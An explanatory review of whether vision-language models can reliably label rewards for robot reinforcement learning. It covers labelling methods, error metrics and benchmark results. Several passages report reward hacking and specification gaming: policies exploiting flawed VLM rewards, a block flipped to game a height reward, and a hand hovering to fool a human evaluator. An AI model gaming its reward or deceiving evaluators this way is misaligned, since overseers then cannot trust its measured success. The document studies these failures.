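# Can the reasoning of internet-trained vision-language models supply reliable reward signals?

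## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video and text as input and produces text. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of material from the internet, and the better ones can describe a photograph, answer questions about a clip and work through a problem in writing. Since about 2023, robotics researchers have also used them to score what a robot did, so that the score can serve as the reward from which the robot learns. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) points out that such systems typically treat the score as correct, and that few teams test the VLM much before building it in.

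In *RoboReward* (2026), Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues describe a robot arm instructed to pull a drawer out. On one attempt, the gripper missed the handle and toppled to the right of it, and the drawer stayed shut. The researchers gave the video to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model with extra training on robot data, and asked for a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The model returned a 5. On another attempt, the arm pulled the drawer open, and the model returned a 2.

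The researchers then asked the model to describe the first video. It described the scene correctly, including the label on a can of green beans, but it also reported fingers closing around the handle and a successful pull, neither of which the video clearly shows. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model fills in a typical story of a robot handling an object when the visual evidence is partial. This is a guess based on a handful of examples, and a description written afterwards may not reflect what produced the score. The scores themselves are clear, and a person watching the videos would have judged both correctly.

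### Reinforcement learning and its reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning to act from feedback. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out in terms of an agent and an environment. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, picks an action, the environment answers with a new observation, and a reward function attaches a number to what happened. One recorded attempt at the task is a rollout (textbooks also say trajectory). The algorithm looks for the policy π whose rollouts collect the most reward on average, which in symbols means maximising

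V^π = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over the rollouts that π produces, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the drawer experiments, an attempt could last 70 steps with a single reward at the end. γ was 0.97, so a reward of 1 that arrives after 70 steps is worth about 0.12 at the start.

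According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the reward function defines what the agent should do, and the algorithm determines how. The designer's intention therefore reaches the policy only through the reward. A simple policy-gradient method runs the policy several times, adds up the reward of each rollout, subtracts the average, and adjusts the network so that actions from above-average rollouts become more likely and actions from below-average ones less likely. If the two drawer videos form a batch, their labels of 5 and 2 average 3.5, so the update pushes the policy towards toppling beside the handle (+1.5) and away from opening the drawer (−1.5). Real batches are larger, and the drawer experiments used a different algorithm, but any algorithm that maximises the label pushes the policy in the same direction.

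Rewards also differ in how often they arrive. A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, so an agent that rarely stumbles on success learns little from it. Reward shaping adds rewards along the way, but these can teach the wrong behavior. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a small reward for touching the ball and so learns to touch it over and over. Shaping does not change the best policy if the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is some function that rates states, because these bonuses cancel along the rollout. A progress score, a graded label for how much of the task is complete, has no such guarantee when the system simply gives it as reward at every step.

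The source of the rollouts also matters. In online learning, the current policy keeps collecting new attempts and learning from them, so the labeller (the VLM that supplies the rewards) has to score behaviour that did not exist when training began. In offline learning, the labeller scores a fixed dataset, and the policy acts in the world only after training. Many systems combine the two, keeping old attempts in a buffer and adding new ones. Levine and colleagues explain the appeal of offline learning by noting that letting a half-trained policy act is expensive and sometimes dangerous. An online policy can drift towards whatever the labeller overrates and produce more of it. Because an offline policy does not act during training, it cannot find new labeller errors to exploit, but it also cannot learn that something it rates highly is useless.

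### Why researchers want an automatic judge

Reward functions are hard to write by hand. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% reported having designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers also asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a small gridworld, where the agent should keep its hunger sated for as many of 200 steps as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, yet 53% of the experts wrote one whose best policy was not the behaviour they wanted. This happened partly because they rated how good each step was on its own, while the algorithm adds up the rewards across steps. If the reward for not being thirsty is too high, the best policy is to stand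 at the water and drink.

Robots make this worse because the designer has to express the goal in terms of something a sensor can measure. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes researchers who wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. Outside a simulator, it may not even be possible to measure that height reliably. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) mentions real systems that detect a successful placement by tracking coloured pixels in part of a camera image.

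People can supply the reward instead. Krakovna and colleagues observe that evaluating an outcome is often easier than specifying it. Defining "open" for the drawer takes some care, for example, but anyone can look and see whether it is open. But a single experiment can produce hundreds or thousands of rollouts, and reviewing them all takes a lot of someone's time. People can also misjudge what they see through a fixed camera. In another case from Krakovna and colleagues, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, and the human evaluator mistook this for a grasp.

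A VLM looks like a substitute for human evaluators. It evaluates outcomes from a plain instruction, as a person does, and avoids the fatigue and hourly wages of human evaluation.

### Four claims in one

The argument for trusting it is that VLMs' general abilities should carry over to reward labelling. Scoring the drawer video takes object recognition, an understanding of the instruction and some reasoning about what changed, and internet training has evidently given VLMs a good deal of each. Lee, Luu and colleagues (2025) confidently make this argument in *Reward Generation via Large Vision-Language Model in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, RG-VLM, uses the "advanced reasoning capabilities" of large VLMs to label data without human involvement, and they credit that reasoning for the better policies that result.

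Nine months later, in *RoboReward*, Lee and colleagues (a different Lee) accepted that the models have these general abilities. But they considered it unclear whether the abilities let current models give rewards that are precise and reliable enough for reinforcement learning.

The RG-VLM work assumed that every rollout in its dataset had completed its instruction, so the model had to judge only which actions contributed, not whether the attempt had failed. The *RoboReward* tests included failures and near misses, such as the closed drawer. RG-VLM's confident result therefore comes from an easier test and doesn't resolve the doubt about whether these models' rewards are reliable.

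It also helps to notice how much the claim bundles together:

1. The labels are accurate: successes score as successes, failures as failures, and partial progress falls in between.
2. Explicit reasoning, the text in which the model works through the evidence before its verdict, is what makes them accurate.
3. The model's confidence is calibrated, so that its stated certainty matches how often it is right.
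4. Policies that learn from the labels do the real task.

A labeller might be accurate because someone fine-tuned it on thousands of scored robot videos, in which case its reasoning may contribute little to that accuracy. Long reasoning can also end in a wrong label. Navasardyan and colleagues found that extra reasoning effort did not remove a bias towards answering "success", and that wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. They read the reasoning of only one model closely, so the pattern may not be general.

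Calibration is separate from accuracy. A labeller that is right four times in five but always reports 99% certainty is fairly accurate and badly calibrated. VLM scores may be poorly calibrated too, since, as *Beyond Pixels* (2026) notes, nobody optimises them to be numerically calibrated, or even smooth, from one robot state to the next.

Accurate-looking labels do not guarantee a good policy either. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Robometer, a model built to output rewards, to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer. Robometer separated successes from failures well on the starting policy's attempts. Training then raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures in which the robot opened a different drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Gumbsch and colleagues report a nut-assembly task in which the VLM's reward rose during training although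 the policy never succeeded. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the policy raises the measured reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task.

### Measuring the errors

A reward label is the number, verdict or preference that the labeller attaches to a step or rollout. A false positive is a failed attempt that the labeller calls a success or, with graded scores, gives too much reward, as when the closed drawer got a 5 instead of a 1. A false negative is a success that the labeller calls a failure or gives too little reward, as when the open drawer got a 2 instead of a 5. Lee and colleagues note in *RoboReward* that over-rewarding a failure can reinforce the wrong behaviour, while under-rewarding a success can weaken the learning signal.

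For graded scores the usual summary is mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the labeller's score r̂ and the true score r over N rollouts:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

For the two drawer videos, the MAE is (|5 − 1| + |2 − 5|) / 2 = 3.5, on a scale where the largest possible error is 4. MAE ignores the direction and pattern of errors, so a labeller with a higher MAE can do less harm than one with a lower MAE. If the true scores lie between 1 and 4 and a labeller adds one point to every rollout, its MAE is 1. This does no harm when attempts have equal length and a single reward at the end, because subtracting the average removes the extra point. If another labeller scores nine rollouts in ten correctly but gives a 5 to every tenth, a failure that deserves a 1, its MAE is only 0.4, but the policy can exploit the false 5s.

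Plain accuracy can overrate a labeller that judges success or failure when one outcome is much more common than the other. Before training, the arm in the drawer experiment succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and failed in 18, so a labeller that answered "failure" every time would be right 90% of the time without looking at the video. Balanced accuracy averages the share of successes labelled correctly and the share of failures labelled correctly. The same labeller would score (0/2 + 18/18) / 2 = 0.50, which is chance. Navasardyan and colleagues use balanced accuracy because the mix of successes and failures varies across their data sources.

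Even a labeller with high balanced accuracy can give a beginner policy most of its positive rewards for failed attempts. Suppose a labeller correctly identifies 90% of successes and 80% of failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.85, and the policy succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts. The labeller marks 27 attempts as successes, of which 9 are real successes and 18 are failures, so two thirds of the positive rewards go to failures. The harm probably depends on which failures are rewarded. No single mistake is reinforced much if the 18 are spread over many kinds of failure, but if the policy opened the same wrong drawer in all of them, it could learn to do that as well as the task.

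### From video to policy

To train a policy from video, the system has to identify what the video shows, reason about it, convert the result to a number, and learn from that number. Errors can enter at any step.

Seeing means detecting from the frames whether the fingers hold the handle. Navasardyan and colleagues estimate that such a detail occupies a few dozen pixels in a shot of the whole workspace. Reasoning turns what is visible into a judgement about the instruction. For example, if the gripper touched the handle but the drawer did not move, the attempt failed. Conversion turns that judgement into a number. It depends on the rubric and the prompt, so the same judgement ("close, but still shut") might become a 1 or a 2. The learning algorithm then uses the number to change the policy, without any further information about the drawer.

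The closed drawer's score of 5 seems to come from an error near the start of the chain, since the model's own description had the objects right but the events wrong. The wrong-drawer openings in *CriticHack* appear near the end, when a policy is optimised against scores that had seemed good enough. MAE and balanced accuracy measure the quality of the score, in the middle of the chain. They cannot separate perception errors from reasoning errors, and they are calculated too early to reflect what the policy later does.

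## How a model's judgement becomes a reward

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs numbers, but a VLM usually produces text. Researchers have developed five main ways to turn that text into numbers. They differ in how much of the attempt the VLM sees, what question it answers, and whether the policy learns directly from the answer or from a reward model, meaning a separate network trained to reproduce the VLM's labels.

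| Route | What the VLM receives | What it returns | What the policy learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text similarity | An image and a description of the goal | Two vectors | The cosine between the vectors |
| Direct scoring | A few steps, the actions and the instruction | A score for each action | The scores |
| Ratings | An image or short segment and the instruction | A category, such as "Good" | A reward model fitted to the ratings |
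| Preference labels | Two images and the goal | The image closer to the goal | A reward model fitted to the comparisons |
| Verdicts and progress scores | A whole attempt, or frames from it | Success or failure, or a degree of completion | The verdict, the score or the change in the score |

Most of the experiments below used VLMs released before 2026. Newer ones may well give better labels, but the way a judgement is converted into a reward is the same for any model.

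### Image-text similarity

The oldest of these routes uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Training on captioned images pulls the embeddings of an image and its own caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a reward by taking the cosine of the angle between the embedding of the goal description and the embedding of the current camera image:

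R(s) = (e_text · e_image) / (‖e_text‖ ‖e_image‖)

The result lies between −1 and 1 and is highest when the two vectors point the same way. If the text embedding were (1, 0), an image at (0.6, 0.8) would get a reward of 0.6 and an image at (0.8, 0.6) would get 0.8, so training would push the policy toward the second scene. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but the arithmetic is the same. CLIP doesn't generate text, so this method involves no explicit reasoning.

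Rocamonde and colleagues used single sentences, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", to train a simulated humanoid to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position. A human rater gave five of the eight tasks a 100% success rate. Putting hands on hips reached 64%, while crossing the arms and standing on one leg stayed at 0%. The researchers suspect that crossed arms look too much like ordinary standing for CLIP to tell them apart, and that the robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. Kneeling succeeded 36% of the time with the simulator's default graphics, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% when the camera was also moved. The humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models.

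An embedding summarises the whole image, so the similarity score can change for reasons unrelated to the task. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that CLIP embeddings from five simulated robot tasks clustered by camera viewpoint instead of by task. Researchers often use the similarity score only to supplement the task reward, as in r = r_task + ρ·r_CLIP, where ρ sets the score's weight.

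### Direct scoring

With a VLM that writes text, a researcher can simply ask for a number. RG-VLM is a full example. It uses data from ALFRED, a simulated household in which, as Zhang, Pertsch and colleagues (2023), in *SPRINT*, explain, the agent picks from discrete actions like "turn left" and "pick up" instead of controlling motors. Lee and colleagues started with about 73,000 recorded attempts, each with a written instruction, and labelled them as follows:

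1. They cut each attempt into windows of 8 transitions, where a transition is one action together with the views before and after it.
2. They joined the views in a window into a single picture and sent it to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google VLM, with the list of actions and the instruction. This query asks the model to analyse what changed between views and how each action contributed to the goal.
3. A further query asks for a score from 0 to 10 for each action, where 10 means that the action contributed fully.
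4. They stored the scores as rewards and trained a policy offline.

The window size is a compromise, because shorter windows need more queries and longer ones produce a picture that is too large or loses detail when the system shrinks it.

For the last step, RG-VLM uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), a common offline algorithm. IQL learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s, and V(s), an estimate of the total to expect from s in general. It then trains the policy to copy the actions in the dataset, with each action weighted by

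w = exp( β(Q(s, a) − V(s)) )

where β is a positive constant. If β is 3, an action that looks 0.2 better than usual gets a weight of about 1.8, and one that looks 0.2 worse gets about 0.55. The VLM's scores therefore mainly change how strongly the policy copies things that the dataset already contains. If every score were zero, Q and V would both be zero, every weight would be 1, and the policy would just imitate the data.

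Direct scores can be inconsistent or uninformative. RG-VLM queries each window separately, so a 6 in one window may not mean the same as a 6 in the next. A model can also use so few of the available scores that they carry almost no information. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked a VLM to score single images of a drawer-opening task from 0 to 1 and fitted a reward model to the answers. The reward model then gave zero throughout an expert attempt that opened the drawer, probably because most of the VLM's scores during training had been 0.

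Scoring actions one at a time can also lead to the mistake that the experts made in the gridworld. Ten mildly useful actions that score 3 each total 30 points, while four very useful ones that score 7 each total 28. Unless the discount factor makes up the difference, the reward favours the longer route.

### Ratings of segments

A category may be easier to assign than a number. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes ERL-VLM, a system whose team overlaps with RG-VLM's. Gemini 1.5 Pro analyses an image or a short segment, then rates it, typically as Bad, Average or Good. In the ALFRED version, Good means the task is complete, Bad means it is not, and Average covers partial completion and steps that seem critical, such as the target object coming into view.

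These ratings train a reward model. For each segment, the system adds up the reward model's predictions and rescales the total to a number R̃ between 0 and 1. It places boundaries R̄₀ = 0 ≤ R̄₁ ≤ … ≤ R̄ₙ = 1 along that range so that each category holds about as many segments as the VLM put there. The probability that a segment belongs to category i is then

P(i) = exp( −(R̃ − R̄ᵢ)(R̃ − R̄ᵢ₊₁) ) / Σⱼ exp( −(R̃ − R̄ⱼ)(R̃ − R̄ⱼ₊₁) )

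When R̃ falls between the boundaries of category i, one bracket is positive and the other is negative, so the exponent is positive and category i is the most likely. With three equal categories and R̃ = 0.5, the probabilities are about 0.32 for Bad, 0.36 for Average and 0.32 for Good. Training adjusts the reward model to bring these probabilities closer to the VLM's ratings.

Early in training, almost everything the policy does is rated Bad, and a reward model can fit these ratings quite well by predicting Bad every time. Luu and colleagues therefore put examples of every category into each training batch and gave rare categories more weight. They also replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with the average absolute difference between predicted probabilities and labels, which reduces the effect of wrong ratings.

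With the same number of queries for each labelling method, ERL-VLM beat two similarity rewards and preference labels in six of seven comparisons. On a real robot arm with 50 human demonstrations per task, it opened a drawer in 60% of trials, compared with 37% for a policy trained with a reward only at the end and 23% for plain imitation.

The weak point of these ratings is where one category ends and the next begins. When Luu and colleagues went from three categories to four, the policies got worse on both tasks where they tested the change. With either two or four categories, the VLM sometimes gave an open drawer its lowest ratings. Even with the number of categories chosen for each task, the Good and Bad ratings matched true success or failure about 90% of the time for sweeping a puck into a hole, but only 65% for the drawer and 67% for getting a ball into a goal. Coarse categories also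 hide differences. A gripper next to the handle and one on the far side of the table may both be rated Bad, which gives the policy no reason to prefer either.

### Preference labels

Asking a VLM to compare images avoids the need for a scoring scale. In RL-VLM-F, Wang and colleagues give a VLM two images from the policy's own attempts and a sentence describing the goal. The VLM first describes both images and any difference between them that matters for the goal. A second prompt includes this description and asks the VLM to label the pair 0 if the first image is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no clear difference. The system discards the −1 pairs and trains a reward model on the rest.

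The training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into the odds of winning a comparison. If the reward model r gives images A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that B is better is

P(B ≻ A) = exp(r(B)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) )

and the loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the VLM's choice:

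L = −log P(chosen ≻ rejected)

Suppose A shows a closed drawer and B a half-open one, and the untrained reward model happens to give them 0.2 and 0.8. Then P(B ≻ A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)) ≈ 0.65. If the VLM chooses B, the loss is −log 0.65 ≈ 0.44. The loss falls fastest when r(B) rises and r(A) drops, each in proportion to 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. Moving both scores by that amount gives about −0.15 and 1.15, and the predicted probability goes up to 0.79. (In practice the update changes the network's weights, which shifts the scores of similar images too.)

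If the VLM wrongly chooses A, the loss is 1.04 and the same kind of step moves each score by 0.65. The closed drawer ends up at about 0.85 and the half-open one at 0.15. The wrong label moves the scores further than the right one would because it contradicts the reward model's existing prediction. Other comparisons then have to correct the scores.

RL-VLM-F repeats this while the policy learns. The policy acts, the system stores new images, the VLM compares some of them, and the updated reward model recalculates the reward of every stored step. RL-VLM-F beat direct scores from a VLM on all seven simulated tasks, which included folding a cloth and straightening a rope. On six of them, it did at least as well as preference labels computed from the benchmark's own reward function. Wang and colleagues made the comparisons easier in the three robot-arm tasks by making the arm invisible so that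 it could not block the view.

Preference labels are least reliable when the images are alike. Wang and colleagues found that the share of correct labels generally rose as the gap in progress between two images grew. Luu and colleagues add that each comparison carries little information, and that a VLM given two equally bad attempts may report a difference that isn't there. Even with better labels, no comparison can establish that either image shows a finished task, because the formula depends only on r(B) − r(A), and adding 100 to every score leaves that difference the same.

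In some tasks, the states have no consistent order. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must keep moving clockwise around a ring. Each position should score higher than the one before it, so after a full circle the starting point would have to score higher than itself. Chen and colleagues add a network that compares the current image with one from a few steps earlier and returns 1 for progress, −1 for regress and 0 for uncertain cases. In the video game Minecraft, the combined reward led to 95% success at milking a cow, compared with 50% for RL-VLM-F.

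*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts RL-VLM-F to fixed datasets. The system draws image pairs from the dataset, trains the reward model once, uses it to label every step and runs IQL. The researchers applied it to a robot that pulls a sleeve up a person's arm, using 485 earlier attempts, including failures, and 4,000 comparisons by GPT-4o. On a robot arm standing in for the person's, the policy covered 83% of the arm on average, compared with 32% for a policy that imitated the same attempts. On a manikin, both covered about 90%. The researchers also saw the VLM mistake a gripped garment for a dressed person and mention a hanger that was not there. They reduced one source of noise by comparing only frames some distance apart in time.

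*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) also drops the reward model and trains the policy directly on the VLM's preferences.

### Success verdicts and progress scores

The most familiar question is whether the robot did the task. The VLM gets the video and the instruction and answers yes or no, and the answer becomes a reward at the end of the attempt. Some systems instead use the probability the model assigns to "yes". A yes-or-no reward needs one query per attempt, but it gives all failures the same zero, and one wrong "yes" rewards everything the robot did. A graded score for the whole episode, like the 1-to-5 scores for the drawer videos, separates near misses from hopeless attempts. Researchers can get this score from a general VLM or from one with extra training on scored robot videos.

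A model can also score progress frame by frame, but the obvious method of showing it the frames in order gives unreliable scores. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the frames of a robot video in order and asked how complete the task was at each one. The percentages tended to rise steadily whether or not the robot did the task well. The model could produce plausible percentages from the order of the frames, making little use of what they showed.

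Generative Value Learning (GVL) removes this shortcut by shuffling the frames. The VLM receives 30 frames from the video in random order and gives each a completion percentage from 0 to 100, with its earlier answers still in view. It is told which frame came first, but not the order of the rest. Without that starting point the task would often be ambiguous, because a video of a drawer opening looks like a drawer closing when played backwards.

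To check the percentages without human scores, Ma and colleagues sort the frames by predicted progress and compare that order with the true one. They call the resulting rank correlation value-order correlation. It is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal. If four consecutive frames receive 0, 40, 30 and 90 percent, the middle two are swapped and the correlation is 0.8. On one large set of demonstrations, GVL averaged 0.74. Asking about each frame separately gave −0.08, so on this data the model needed to see the frames together. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, the median was 0.12, and it rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one solved example.

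Ma and colleagues also used the correlation to detect success, treating an attempt as a failure if its frames were too hard to put back in order. This method was right 71% of the time on six simulated tasks. When asked directly whether an attempt had succeeded, the same model was right 62% of the time, and 63% if it reasoned in writing first. With the direct question, only about a third of the attempts marked as successes had succeeded (a precision of 0.33).

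However, order is only an indirect sign of success. A robot that reaches smoothly for a drawer and stops halfway could get a perfect correlation, because the correlation doesn't depend on whether the last frame scored 50 or 100. A bad camera angle can also make a good attempt look disordered. DROID, a large collection of household robot recordings, averaged −0.01, and Ma and colleagues found that the arm or the object was out of sight in many of its low-scoring videos.

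The frame scores can also guide learning. In offline training on seven real tasks, Ma and colleagues gave more weight to actions after which the predicted progress rose. Success improved on four tasks, stayed the same on one and fell on two. The two tasks that got worse, opening a drawer and removing gears, also had the lowest correlations, and the researchers attribute this to a camera view too coarse to show progress. With ten trials per task, some of these differences could be chance. Using the change in progress is still sensible, because a policy that receives the progress score itself at every step can collect reward by waiting at 60%, whereas the change is zero while it waits.

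### What RG-VLM's results show

Lee and colleagues tested RG-VLM on 100 ALFRED tasks of one to six subtasks each, and measured what share of each task the agent completed. When agents started from the same position as in the dataset, those trained with RG-VLM scored 1.12 to 3.15 times as high as those trained on similarity rewards from CLIP, the comparable model BLIP-2, and RoboCLIP, which compares a series of images with the text. Random starting positions cut RG-VLM's performance by 39%, compared with 48% for RoboCLIP and 50% for a sparse reward of 1 at the final step. Adding that sparse reward to RG-VLM's scores improved results by a factor of 1.14 on average. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged task completion with 93.4% accuracy on 500 attempts.

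The VLM's scores alone may have done no better than the best similarity reward. In the comparison with similarity rewards, the RG-VLM agent learned from both the VLM's scores and the sparse reward, while the similarity agents, as Lee and colleagues describe them, learned from similarity alone. RG-VLM's advantage over the best similarity reward was a factor of 1.12, which disappears if the sparse reward accounts for a factor of 1.14. This calculation is rough because 1.14 is an average.

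The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Gemini is far more capable than CLIP, and in RG-VLM it also receives several views at once and a list of the actions. Any of these differences could explain the gain. A direct test would keep the model and its inputs the same and remove only the query that asks for analysis. Lee and colleagues report no such test. Wang and colleagues ran one for preference labels, and removing the analysis lowered success on three of four tasks.

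A bigger problem is that all the attempts in the dataset had supposedly succeeded, so the sparse reward was already correct and imitation alone would teach useful behaviour. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained offline algorithms, including IQL, with rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the true ones, and still got good policies on many standard datasets. Offline algorithms avoid actions whose consequences the data do not cover, so if the data contain mostly competent behaviour, staying close to that behaviour is enough to produce a good policy.

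Venkataraman and colleagues' drawer-opening experiments make the same point with VLM labels. They trained IQL on data from a policy that acted at random and on data from an expert, and measured how often the resulting policy opened the drawer:

| Source of the rewards | Random data | Expert data |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VLM preference labels | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.00 | 0.99 |
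| The same reward for every step | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Preference labels with 75% deliberately reversed | 0.00 | 0.92 |

Label quality decided whether the policy worked on the random data, but on the expert data even mostly backwards labels gave 92% success. RG-VLM's data probably fall in between, because the attempts all reach the goal but do not always take the best path. The rewards made some difference there, since the agents differed by up to a factor of three. The smaller drop from random starting positions is perhaps the best evidence for RG-VLM, because copying the recorded actions helps less when the agent begins somewhere new. But Li and colleagues recommend training with deliberately wrong rewards as a control. Without an agent trained on random scores plus the sparse reward, it is hard to say how much of RG-VLM's result comes from the content of its labels.

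The 93.4% accuracy does not fill this gap. If the 500 attempts came from the same dataset, they were all successes, and a model that always answered "complete" would have scored 100%. The figure would then mean that Gemini missed 6.6% of successes, and it would not show how often Gemini accepts a failure. It also measures a different judgement from the one RG-VLM uses. A model can recognise that the mug ended up in the sink and still give an 8 to a pointless turn along the way. Lee and colleagues did not compare the 0-to-10 scores with any reference, so the accuracy of the labels the policy learned from is unknown.

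## How accurate the labels are

To measure a labeller's accuracy, researchers need recorded attempts with known outcomes, including a good share of failures. Most robot datasets are unsuitable because they consist largely of successful demonstrations by a person or an expert policy. Two teams worked around this in 2026. For RoboRewardBench, the test that accompanies *RoboReward*, Lee and colleagues mostly turned successes into failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues mostly gathered naturally occurring failures.

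### Scores from 1 to 5

Most RoboRewardBench videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations pooled from many laboratories. These demonstrations all succeeded, so each gets a 5 for its original instruction. To create lower scores, Lee and colleagues kept the video and used language models to write new instructions that it fulfils only partly or not at all. In one example, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. It would deserve partial credit for moving the right object if the instruction had been to put the pepper on the shelf, and a 1 if the instruction had been to clean the pot. The researchers also cut some successful videos short before the task was complete.

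Another 1,000 videos, including some of unstaged failures, come from RoboArena, where human evaluators ran robot policies on tasks they chose and scored each attempt's progress.

The scoring rubric considers only the final state. A 5 means that it meets every requirement, and a 4 that it misses one minor requirement. A 3 means good progress with a major requirement or several requirements unmet, a 2 means a small but insufficient change, and a 1 means no relevant change. A person checked each test example and threw out those whose label the video did not justify, which left 2,831 episodes. Lee and colleagues then gave 22 models the videos and instructions and asked for scores. The general models all date from 2025, and these are some of their mean absolute errors:

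| Model | Overall MAE | RoboArena only | Best and worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.16 to 1.59 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.21 to 1.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, preview | 0.85 | 1.23 | 0.28 to 1.79 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.26 to 1.72 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct 8B | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.42 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.30 to 2.07 |
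| Gemini 3 Flash, preview | 0.92 | 1.06 | 0.10 to 1.72 |

The lowest error, 0.67, belonged to RoboReward 8B, which Lee and colleagues had trained for this purpose.

A labeller that ignored the video and always answered 3 would have an MAE of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common. This is only a rough baseline, since the real mix of scores may differ. Most of the models had a clearly lower error, but the four weakest had a higher one. A good general model was off by somewhat less than one point on average.

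That average can hide serious mistakes, since MAE doesn't reflect the pattern of errors. In another of Lee and colleagues' examples, the instruction was to move a toy monkey on top of a yellow towel. In the final frame, the gripper still seemed to be holding the monkey above the towel, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt a 5.

A model's average error is also a poor guide to its accuracy in any particular laboratory. GPT-5 was off by 0.28 on recordings of a robot setting a table and making coffee, but by 1.37 on recordings of two arms handling a towel. No model had an error below 1.0 on the towel recordings. The order of the models also changes from one dataset to another. Gemini 3 Pro had a much smaller error than GPT-5 on a set of picking and stacking tasks (0.40 against 1.17), but a much larger one when a robot had to push objects into position without grasping them (1.49 against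 0.87). Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was also inconsistent, although Google DeepMind trained it partly to estimate progress. It came 11th of 22 overall and had the largest error on a single dataset of any model in the table.

RoboArena is probably the part of the test closest to reinforcement learning, because its failures come from policies attempting the task. It supplies over a third of the episodes but counts for only about 4% of the overall score, which weights all 23 datasets equally. A wheelchair-arm dataset with 19 episodes counts just as much. This matters for some models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, which ranked 5th overall but 18th on RoboArena.

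GPT-5 mini's lead also calls for some caution, because the model helped make the test. It analysed the demonstration videos, planned the altered instructions and rejected examples whose scores it judged wrong. The people who did the final check saw its explanation beside each label. Its involvement could bias the test towards examples where GPT-5 mini's score agrees with the label. On RoboArena, where people assigned the original scores, two Qwen models were slightly more accurate than GPT-5 mini, which still beat the other OpenAI models and all the Google models.

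### Success or failure

FailBench requires only a yes-or-no judgment of whether a robot's attempt succeeded. Navasardyan and colleagues screened about 30 public datasets and kept 14, 12 of real robots and 2 of simulated ones. They drew 2,197 attempts from these, including 1,176 failures, and kept the original researchers' outcome labels. Three quarters of the failures happened while a policy or a human operator was trying to succeed. In most of the others, a person made the mistake on purpose or researchers altered the data afterwards. The team inspected about a quarter of the samples by hand and replaced any whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

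The evaluation covered 13 detectors: six general VLMs, two models trained for robot work and five specialists in failure detection. Each detector received the instruction and a recording of the attempt, sometimes from several cameras. Models that could not take video received 32 evenly spaced frames. The results below are balanced accuracies, for which chance is 0.50. The overall figure is the mean over 13 of the 14 sources, because the 14th contains only failures.

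| Detector | Overall | Staged errors (RoboFAC) | Moving items between bins (PhAIL) | Human-operated arms (RH20T) | Contact-rich assembly (REASSEMBLE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (2025) | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
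| Mean of all 13 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

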